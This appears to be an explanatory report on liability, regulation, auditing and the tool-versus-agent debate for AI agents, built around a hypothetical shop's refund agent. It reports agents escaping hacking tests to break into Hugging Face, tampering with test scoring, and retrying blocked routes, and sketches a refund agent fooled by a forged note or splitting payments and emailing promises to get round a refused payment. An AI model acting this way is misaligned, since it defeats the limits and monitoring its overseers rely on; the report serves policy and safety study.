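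MAS has meanwhile issued firmer rules on AI in general. Its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, dated 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions and, as Digital Policy Alert notes, expressly cover AI agents. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that institutions need an inventory of their AI and a way to assess its risks by October 2027, and rigorous testing, monitoring and human control by October 2028. They remain accountable for AI that another company built or runs. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports that an institution should consider limiting, suspending or replacing such a service if it can't bring the risk within acceptable limits. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance on agents.

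Breaching guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is not an offence, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk. This gives a bank that needs its regulator's goodwill a strong incentive to comply.

| Text | Force | Who it concerns | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding, with fines | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
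| MAS guidelines on AI risk | Supervisory expectations | Financial institutions in Singapore | October 2027 and October 2028 |
| SAFR | Proposal | Financial institutions in Singapore | July 2026 |
| IMDA's framework | Voluntary advice | Any organisation in Singapore that uses agents | January 2026 |

The most precise instructions for controlling an agent are therefore in non-binding texts. The binding EU duties are more general and leave an operator more room to record everything but react late.

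### What each company holds

Suppose that a customer's bank asks who was responsible for the €180 payment. The evidence is spread over at least three companies.

| | Holds | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The prompts and replies, if it stores them; the full reasoning; the history of changes to the model | The shop's limits; whether the money arrived |
| Shop, as operator | The trace, the written scope, the forged note and the order | The model's full reasoning and internal activity |
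| Payment company, as the tool's owner | The instruction, the login used and the account that received the money | The note, the price of the order and the reason for the payment |

The developer could check whether an update had made the model more likely to treat forged notes as genuine, but it wouldn't know that the payment was wrong unless the shop told it. The shop can't tell whether the same model is making the same mistake at a hundred other shops. Only the developer could notice that, and it would need the shops to report their cases or let it read their traffic.

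IMDA's framework adds to the chain companies that supply a platform for building agents and companies that assemble the finished system. It advises operators to settle each party's obligations by contract and to ask for logs of tool calls, separate identities for agents and narrowly limited keys. If a supplier offers none of these, the operator should find another supplier or give the agent less access to sensitive data. A small shop usually lacks a large bank's power to insist on such terms and will have to accept the standard contract.

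The EU AI Act requires deployers and providers to each keep only the logs under their own control. The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with whoever supplies its tools, setting out the information and technical access it needs to meet its duties. But the Act exempts suppliers who offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence, which covers many of the MCP servers that programmers download. An agent built from such tools may therefore have no supplier who is required to provide that information or access.

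### Who pays when an agent does harm

The best-known case about a company's automated promises involves a chatbot on Air Canada's website. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

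In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

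The decision binds no other court, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, the decision's reasoning applies at least as well to an agent. If the refund agent emails a customer a promise of €60 for a broken kettle, the shop would have trouble arguing that the customer should not have believed the email.

A California statute, AB 316, bars a related defense. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. AB 316 therefore doesn't make an operator liable for everything its agent does, and it doesn't set how liability is split between developer and operator.

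ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California also sued a developer, OpenAI, in November 2026. In the suit, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The number is the state's allegation.

In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer may also be liable for defects that arise later from its updates or from its failure to supply a security update.

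Under the directive, people can claim compensation only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not for purely financial losses or for property and data used only for professional purposes. If an agent on someone's home computer deletes their family photographs, they may have a claim against its manufacturer. The shop whose agent deletes its order database has no such claim, and neither does a customer whose €38 went to the wrong person. Any claim they have depends on contracts and ordinary national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

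These rules give companies mixed incentives to keep records. A log full of unanswered alerts could help a claimant prove that the operator should have foreseen the harm, so a cynical operator might prefer not to keep one. Under the directive, if a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer only has to disclose evidence it has, so a company that never kept a log has no log to disclose. The court may still presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The AI Act's duty to keep logs addresses this problem for high-risk systems, but it doesn't cover the refund agent.

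### Judging an agent by what it does

Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew, and monitoring seldom shows that an agent intended anything. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that the law treat AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions. The law would judge the programs by objective standards of conduct and hold the people and companies that design and deploy them responsible.

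In some fields, the law already judges people by their conduct, whatever they were thinking. A driver who runs someone over, for example, is liable if a reasonable driver would have stopped. Ayres and Balkin add that a company should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If the shop would be liable for an employee who paid €180 on a €38 order, it should be liable when software does the same. A court could decide this without first establishing whether the software followed a forged note or had a goal of its own.

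The proposal also makes monitoring part of the legal standard. For defamation and copyright, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether a company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk, such as adding filters and updating them as it learned of problems. For refunds, the test might be whether a reasonable shop would have compared each payment with the price of the order. That check costs almost nothing and would have blocked the €180 payment, so a shop without it would have a weak defence.

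It is hard to set a standard for agents that do something no employee could. A careful clerk is a fair comparison for one refund, but no clerk handles 2,500 a day in exactly the same way. The agent may make fewer mistakes than the clerk and still repeat one of them hundreds of times in a morning. A court that compared only error rates would call the agent careful, while one that looked at the repeated mistake might find that the shop should have had a daily limit. Objective standards also help little where a statute requires intent by design, as most criminal statutes do.

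### Blaming the nearest person

Blame for an automated system's failure can also fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as the part of a car that crumples in a crash protects the driver.

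Two of her cases are the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Official accounts of both emphasized the operators' errors. Elish argues that design and automation had also made those errors likely. On Flight 447, for example, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the crew suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions.

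The refund agent could put an employee in the same position. If the shop asks one person to approve 2,500 payments a day, the log will name that person as the approver of the €180 refund. A manager who looks only at the log will blame them, though nobody could have examined every case. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries commentary by law firms, makes a similar point about doctors, lawyers and financial advisers who approve an agent's work. After an error, the question will be whether they exercised the independent judgement their profession requires, so routine approval can weaken their own defence as well as the company's safeguards.

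Well-meant guidance can make the problem worse. IMDA holds both the organisation and "the humans who oversee" an agent accountable for its actions. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, flagging reviewers with unusual patterns, and sometimes requiring written reasons. This data can show that a reviewer has too many cases, but a manager could also use it as evidence that the reviewer was careless.

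It is fair to hold an employee responsible for approving €180 on a €38 kettle if they had the order in front of them, several minutes to read it and the power to refuse, but not if they had eight seconds and a summary written by the agent. Before blaming anyone, the shop should therefore find out what that person could see, how long they had and whether they could have stopped the payment. Article 26 of the EU AI Act supports this approach for high-risk systems, since it requires the deployer to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

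Small companies can also end up in the crumple zone. If the developer's contract excludes liability for the model's mistakes and the payment company's terms treat every instruction from a valid login as authorised, a shop that uses the agent pays for a failure that none of its staff could have prevented. The Mondaq article calls the wider difficulty of assigning responsibility the "many hands problem". When an agent has handled some cases wrongly for six months, the developer, the monitoring team and the operator may each have made choices that seemed reasonable at the time.

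### Who checks the monitoring

An operator that reports on its own monitoring has an interest in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify the safety claims of leading AI companies, much as accountants verify their finances. It defines four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice. The second, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on what the company tells the auditor. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

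They also want auditors to choose their own methods, disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a company they audit. Audit findings should lapse when the facts behind them change. For instance, an audit of the refund agent's monitor would expire when the developer updated the model.

OpenAI has begun to admit outsiders on more limited terms. On 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms of these agreements in his newsletter, thezvi.

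| Assessor | What it will examine | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including what existing monitors missed | The first phase covers only that run |
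| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training; six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by ITPro, assessors can receive source code, training data, records from monitoring systems and versions of a model from different stages of training, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will set its own priorities within the run it examines.

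The assessors still have much less access than an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Staff can point out problems that an outsider wouldn't think to look for, but they may say less when their employer knows about the conversation.

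Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the teams, and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine isn't neutral, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but much of its evidence comes from the assessors' own announcements. Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public.

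OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR, the US public broadcaster, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The company presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Mowshowitz notes that it does not mention the September pledge when doing so. He welcomes the assessments as a first step but concludes that they don't fulfil the pledge, and the published terms support his conclusion.

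The rules on publication are more encouraging, at least for Apollo. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms look better than those that applied in June, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's published evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

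An earlier outside review of OpenAI's monitoring found weaknesses, most of which OpenAI says it has since fixed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second, broader review of the monitors, but not on its scope. None of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, such as whether staff pause an activity when they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. Checking that would require incident records and candid interviews, and access is weakest for those.

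Even with better access, outsiders would still have to read what they receive. Three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

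Nobody will send a team of six to examine a shop that sells kettles, but an insurer could put pressure on it. Brundage and colleagues see insurers and large buyers as possible sources of such pressure on AI companies. Before covering the shop against wrong refunds, the insurer could plant a few wrong refunds at times the shop doesn't choose, and set the premium by how many the shop stops before the money leaves.

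## Should AI agents still be treated as tools?

An insurer that covered the shop against wrong refunds would treat the refund agent much like a delivery van: the shop owns it, so the shop answers for the damage. After the incidents of summer 2026, some researchers argued that people can't plan for an agent that looks for ways around a refusal as they would for a van. Others replied that such talk lets companies avoid blame. The two sides often talk past each other, because calling an agent a tool can answer three separate questions:

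- What is the system? It may pursue goals or only carry out fixed steps.
- How should developers build it? It could act by itself or only give advice.
- How should people treat it? They have to decide whom to blame for its mistakes and what to expect it to do next.

Someone can consistently believe that the refund agent pursues a goal, that the shop should have bought a program that only gives advice, and that the shop is still responsible for the refunds. None of these beliefs settles a fourth question, about moral status: whether an agent can itself be wronged.

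### What kind of system an agent is

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a system will do. Taking the physical stance means working from what the system is made of. Taking the design stance means assuming that it works as its maker intended, so an alarm clock will ring at the time someone set. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as having beliefs and goals and working out what would be sensible for it to do. Hardly anyone can predict a chess program's next move from its code, but a good player can often predict it by assuming that the program "wants" to win.

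For Dennett, a system has beliefs in the only sense that matters if people can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. But treating it this way has to add to what people could already predict. Someone could say that a lectern believes it is in the best spot in the room and wants to stay there, but people can predict that it will stay put without assuming this.

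Behaviour alone can also mislead. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe can look as though it wants to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. This definition excludes the rock, because it would behave the same way in a wider pipe.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left 30%. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. It should also go left if the cheese odds stay at their original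 value but the ice starts sending it the wrong way three times in four.

The same kind of experiment can distinguish a goal from a means. The mouse responds to changes in the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so it would have no reason to respond if position no longer mattered. The shop could similarly test whether its agent tries to get customers paid or only to close cases. In a test copy of its system, it would let cases close whether or not the payment went through, and tell the agent so. If the agent then stopped dealing with failed payments, it had probably been treating payment as a means of closing the case.

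| System | Does talk of goals improve predictions? | Would it behave differently if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely; "it heats below 19°C" predicts as much | No, but its designer would have built it differently |
| Script that refunds every order marked "broken" | No; the code is short enough to read | No, but its programmer would rewrite it |
| Refund agent | Yes; nobody can predict its next call by reading the model's billions of numbers | Often, if its prompt or a tool result reveals the change |

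If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would keep operating as before. A designer who knew about the change would have made a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say much the same about programs that learn by trial and reward. The training process adapts, but the finished program usually doesn't, because its parameters no longer change.

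A language model's weights are also fixed after training, but the refund agent can learn of a change from its prompt, much as a person can in conversation. Suppose the payment tool reports that money sent to expired cards never arrives. If the agent stops sending refunds to those cards and emails the customer that an employee will arrange the refund another way, it passes the test in that case. The script would keep sending money to expired cards until a programmer noticed.

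The test is harder to apply to real systems than to mice. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define which parts of a model count as adjustable rules, so two diagrams of essentially the same system can give different answers, one containing an agent and the other none. The paper also calls the method theoretical rather than practical. Kenton and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes.

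The question "Is it an agent?" may therefore have no single answer. The shop can still run a test in which it changes what a tool does and sees whether the agent adjusts. Passing doesn't show whether the agent is conscious, and an agent can pass in one run without having a goal that lasts into the next.

### Whether AI should act or only advise

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes much better than most people, but it only shows the route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

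*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. A tool works out which action would best achieve an aim and explains the result to a user, while an agent works out the action and carries it out. If someone asked such a system to prevent human suffering, it might produce one plan to cure all diseases and another to kill everybody, and a person who read both plans could reject the second.

Karnofsky had discussed AI a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn wanted researchers to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it strayed from expected behaviour. Tool AI would have less need for tripwires because it would lack the ability to act. Operators of agents have mostly chosen something closer to tripwires, letting the system act and trying to stop it in time if it strays.

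A tool version of the refund agent would read the order, recommend a €38 refund and stop. An employee would then make the payment. Doing this for every refund would take at least as much staff time as approving each one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied in 2012 that most software doesn't work like Google Maps. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without asking for anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could approve them. Yudkowsky thought people noticed advisory software more because it communicated with them.

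He also doubted that approval would help much with difficult plans. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody may be able to verify the claim before trying it. Asking for a plan that people understand would require someone to define understanding precisely enough for a machine to aim at it. Advice can also affect events. If developers rewarded an adviser for accurate forecasts, it could warn the shop that a supplier was about to fail, and the shop might then cancel its orders and cause the failure.

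The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a company whose AI waits for a person to approve each step is slower and pays more in wages than one whose AI acts directly. He also argued that agents would become more capable, because a system that chooses its own actions can also choose what to look up, which experiment to run and how long to think. If he is right, developers who build only tools will lose customers to those who build agents, even if everyone agrees that tools are safer.

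Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, doubted that competition would lead to a single powerful agent with open-ended aims. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI could become very capable as a collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. Some services could be agents in a modest sense. For example, one might design a circuit and another test it, but neither would need aims beyond its task. Other services would develop new ones.

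By 2025, companies were selling agents, and the debate had turned to what they should stop building. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. People could use the system for research or to guard ordinary agents. As a guard, it would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and software would block the action if that chance was too high. In the shop, it might estimate a 95% probability that a €180 refund on a €38 order was wrong. The paper sets out a research plan and doesn't show that such a system would match the abilities of agents.

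In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues, all then at Hugging Face, ranked AI systems by how much control people hand over to them. The scale runs from models whose output has no effect on what a program does to systems that write and run new code. They argued that the risks to people rise with the amount of control handed over, and they opposed building systems that write and run their own code without limits set in advance. Their objection doesn't cover a programming agent in a sandbox, as long as the sandbox contains it.

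### What has come true since 2025

Gwern's argument about competition has held up best so far. Anthropic made automatic checks the default in Claude Code after users had approved nearly every request, and the download figures suggest that programmers increasingly install tools that act. The bank that spent more on overseeing its agent than on computing had the incentive he described. But most stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code are still short, so much of its everyday use is closer to using a tool that returns to the user often.

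Karnofsky's picture fitted the chatbots that preceded agents, which mostly wrote text for people to use or ignore. He had also noticed that some software can run as either a tool or an agent. IBM's Watson, for example, ran as an agent when it answered questions by itself on the quiz show Jeopardy!. This turned out to be true of language models too, since the same model can give advice in a chat window and pay refunds when a harness connects it to a payment tool. Yudkowsky had predicted something similar when he wrote that tools and agents would differ less on the inside than on the outside. This is useful to operators like the shop, which can turn its agent back into an adviser in a minute by removing the payment tool.

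The evidence only partly supports Yudkowsky's doubts about approval. Anthropic's testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through, but those commands were clearly dangerous ones that the testers could have recognised. Yudkowsky was worried about plans too difficult for anyone to check, which the experiment didn't include.

Much of what companies sell resembles Drexler's services, such as the refund agent, which has one job and three tools. But one general model usually does the work that he expected specialised systems to share, and limiting an agent's task doesn't guarantee that it will stay within limits when carrying it out. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents received limited hacking tasks, and some left the test to look for help elsewhere. This is a stronger objection to a lax version of Drexler's proposal than to the proposal itself, since he also wanted firm limits on time and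 resources.

It is too early to judge Scientist AI, but companies have moved in the other direction. One layer of OpenAI's monitoring, for example, is itself an agent that runs code to investigate other agents. The industry has also largely ignored the recommendation in the paper by Mitchell and her co-authors. The paper's claim that risk rises with the control people give up fits the summer's incidents, which involved agents that could write and run code with nobody watching each step. Agents of that kind broke into the company where the paper was written, a year and a half after it came out.

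### The case for treating agents as tools

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made the moral case for treating robots as tools in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). By "slaves" she meant servants that people own. She argued that people are fully responsible for robots because they determine robots' goals and behaviour, either directly or by deciding how the robots learn. She also argued that treating a robot as a person encourages people to blame it for what its maker or owner did. By this reasoning, the shop is responsible for the €180 payment even though nobody there typed the instruction, because it chose the agent, gave it the payment tool and set the ceiling.

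Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add a practical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use the phrase to describe current AI, predict its near future and advise on how to treat it. They count electricity as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

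They separate what a system is capable of from the power it has to change its surroundings. People who fear superintelligence often assume that a very capable system will gain power, and so concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping it from gaining power. They want neither to leave safety to the model nor to have a person approve every action, which they expect to become a rubber stamp. Between these extremes, they list methods that engineers already use. Besides monitoring, least privilege and reversible actions, these include:

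- Audits test a system before it goes into use and at intervals afterwards.
- Fail-safes put a system into a safe state when something breaks.
- Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a threshold, as the shop's daily limit on refunds does.

They use email to explain why they want defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because that depends on what the user does with it. Spam filters and browser warnings can catch the fraud later. The payment tool's check on the price of an order is the same kind of defence.

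Several people repeated the argument about responsibility after the break-in at Hugging Face. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented it. She argued that talk of autonomy and intent benefits OpenAI by excusing the company and making its products sound powerful. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) likewise calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writes that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server.

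People can hold this view without thinking that agents are harmless. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues there is little evidence that agents act of their own volition, but points out that software can do terrible damage without volition. Archer (2026) also grants in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that AI systems pose risks.

The incidents did expose a weakness in the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system that took its orders too literally would fail in low-stakes settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be shut down and redesigned. But OpenAI's and AISI's agents did their damage during tests, the stage at which such failures are supposed to be harmless. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in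 the newsletter AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

They still believe that known methods would have prevented the break-in and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they no longer think those methods are enough for the future. Controlling more capable agents will take new research, tools that companies can easily adopt, and changes in how the companies work.

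### The case for planning around a goal-seeker

A barrier that stops 99 failures in 100 works well when a machine fails at random. But a system that looks for another route whenever something blocks it may face many barriers in a row, and it needs to find only one gap. If each new route has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39% after 50 attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 95% after 300.

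In practice, an agent's attempts to get past a barrier aren't independent. If the operator has closed every route, a thousand attempts will all fail. But an agent can learn from each refusal, and agents that share a message board can learn from one another. A barrier's success against ordinary faults is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an agent that keeps looking for a way past it.

A script that can't finish its work stops or repeats the same error, but an agent may try something else. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that agents with tasks they couldn't complete as intended looked for other ways to pass the test, including interfering with its scoring. One agent wrote, "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).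 Someone who expected only malfunctions would have checked whether the agents could do their tasks, but would have had no reason to ask how they might pursue their goals if they couldn't.

Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the break-in, as writing that it felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that future groups of agents could hide their tracks better, so there may never be such a clear warning again.

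Her percentage is a personal impression, and nobody knows how far away a takeover is. The case for planning as if an agent pursues goals doesn't depend on that percentage, or on agents having feelings. The Nation accepts that agents can't feel excitement but says they can act as though they do. An operator can likewise use Dennett's intentional stance to predict an agent's behaviour without deciding what, if anything, goes on inside it.

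The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published both descriptions of the incident. On 17 August, it called the break-in a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complicated, tightly linked systems make almost inevitable. On 1 September, its *On the Loose* (2026) called the break-in an early example of a system that had "gone rogue". *On the Loose* also notes that the agents never copied their model out of OpenAI. They reached the internet but kept running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could still switch them off once it knew what they were doing.

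### When an agent is refused and tries another way

The agent that looked for another way into the Medicare website after being refused is a fair test, because its behavior fits both views. On the tool view, somebody gave a program internet access it didn't need, or failed to tell it what a refusal meant. On the other view, the agent was trying to complete a task and the refusal was an obstacle.

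Trying again after a failure doesn't prove much by itself, since simple programs do it too. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) describes the worm that the student Robert Tappan Morris released in 1988, which infected about 6,000 computers within a day, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. If one way of getting into a machine failed, the worm could try another. But Morris had written all of these methods into its code, so once engineers had closed those holes, it had no other way in.

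The two views differ more clearly in what they predict after the operator closes the second route.

| | Tool view | Goal-seeker view |
|---|---|---|
| What happens next | The fault returns only where the same conditions return | The agent tries a third route, especially if it can't finish the task within the rules |
| What to monitor | Permissions, changes to settings, error rates, and whether staff follow procedures | What the agent does after each refusal, every possible way out, how long it has been stuck, and messages between agents |
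| When to restart | After fixing the known fault | After testing other routes and removing anything the agent left behind |
| What it may overlook | Routes that nobody thought of | Careless staff and poor management |

OpenAI accidentally ran something close to this experiment in July, when it blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the hacking tests. Agents reached the internet again the next day. The goal-seeker view predicts this better than the tool view does. A supporter of the tool view could correctly reply that OpenAI had left a hole open, but an engineer who expected the agents to look for holes might have searched for them before restarting the tests.

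Other evidence supports treating agents as tools. In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, stating the scope more clearly prevented most of the simulated supply-chain attacks, much as adjusting a tool's settings would. But the remaining attacks are still too many for an operator whose agent makes thousands of attempts. Correcting Mythos 5 about its target didn't help, so operators can't rely on better instructions with every model.

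The outside researchers disagree with Khlaaf about what the agents knew. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a New York Times analysis, reports that Ryan Greenblatt said the model understood that it shouldn't attack Hugging Face and that it was breaking the rules. An operator can plan without resolving this disagreement, because the rule didn't stop the agent, whether the agent understood it or only produced text that mentioned it.

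Suppose a customer's forged note persuades the shop's agent to pay €180 on the €38 order, and the improved payment tool refuses. An operator who treats the agent as a tool counts the refusal, sees that the limit worked and looks into it if refusals become more common. An operator who plans for a goal-seeker also asks how else the agent could get €180 to the customer. The agent could try five payments of €36, but the limit on total refunds for an order would stop all but the first. It could also pay €38 and email the customer a promise of another €142. No payment rule covers an email, and after the Air Canada case, the shop might have to keep the promise.

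The shop's rule that a refusal ends the run would prevent both. If the shop relaxed that rule to save employees' time, it would need to check every email that follows a refused payment. This takes little work, because refusals should be rare. Searching all 2,500 daily cases for every possible workaround would take far more work and produce many false alarms.

Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, recommends something similar for long tasks. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), an article on the break-in, reports his criticism that OpenAI relied on a single assessment of the model's intent, made at the start of the test with too little context. An agent can gain new abilities as it works. After each change, Alabi would decide again what the agent can do, which tools it may use and whether it should continue. If the refund agent obtained an employee's password halfway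 through a case, the limits that seemed adequate at the start would no longer be enough.

### Goal-seekers with owners

People have long planned for animals to pursue their own goals while holding the owners responsible for what the animals do. A dog owner builds a fence expecting the dog to look for gaps. If the dog gets out and bites someone, the owner is still responsible, whatever the dog intended. Many legal systems make the keepers of some animals pay for harm the animals cause, even if the keepers were careful.

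The two views can be combined because they answer different parts of the third question. Operators need to predict whether an agent will try another route, and they should use whichever view predicts this best. Legislators and courts can decide who pays when the agent succeeds on other grounds, such as who could have prevented the harm. AI as Normal Technology now recommends a very similar combination of holding companies responsible, investing in controlling agents and strengthening defences against particular dangers.

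Planning for an agent that will pursue goals may even make it harder for the operator to avoid blame. If a shop's monitoring plan includes "the agent may promise by email what the payment tool refused", the shop can't argue that nobody could have foreseen such an email. A cynical manager might leave that risk out of the plan, but after so many published incidents, a claim of surprise is less believable.

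Khlaaf's concern about language still applies, because the sentence "the agent was determined to pay the customer" moves attention from the people who set up the payment tool to the agent. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, dislikes accounts of agents "giddy with excitement" and prefers the dry style of an air-crash report. The shop's report could read: "After the payment tool refused €180, the agent sent five smaller requests in 40 seconds. The tool accepted one. No employee received an alert." An engineer can use that report to plan for goal-seeking, and a court can use it to ask why there was no alert.

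The sides still disagree about where developers should spend money. Many safety researchers see the incidents as failures of alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developer intended) and expect the problem to get worse as models learn to reason covertly. Narayanan and Kapoor think extra spending on outside controls would currently achieve more. The shop has little part in this dispute because it rents its model and can't retrain it. It can only choose another model or improve its limits and monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic can work on both alignment and outside controls, and better alignment also leaves the controls with fewer escape attempts to block.

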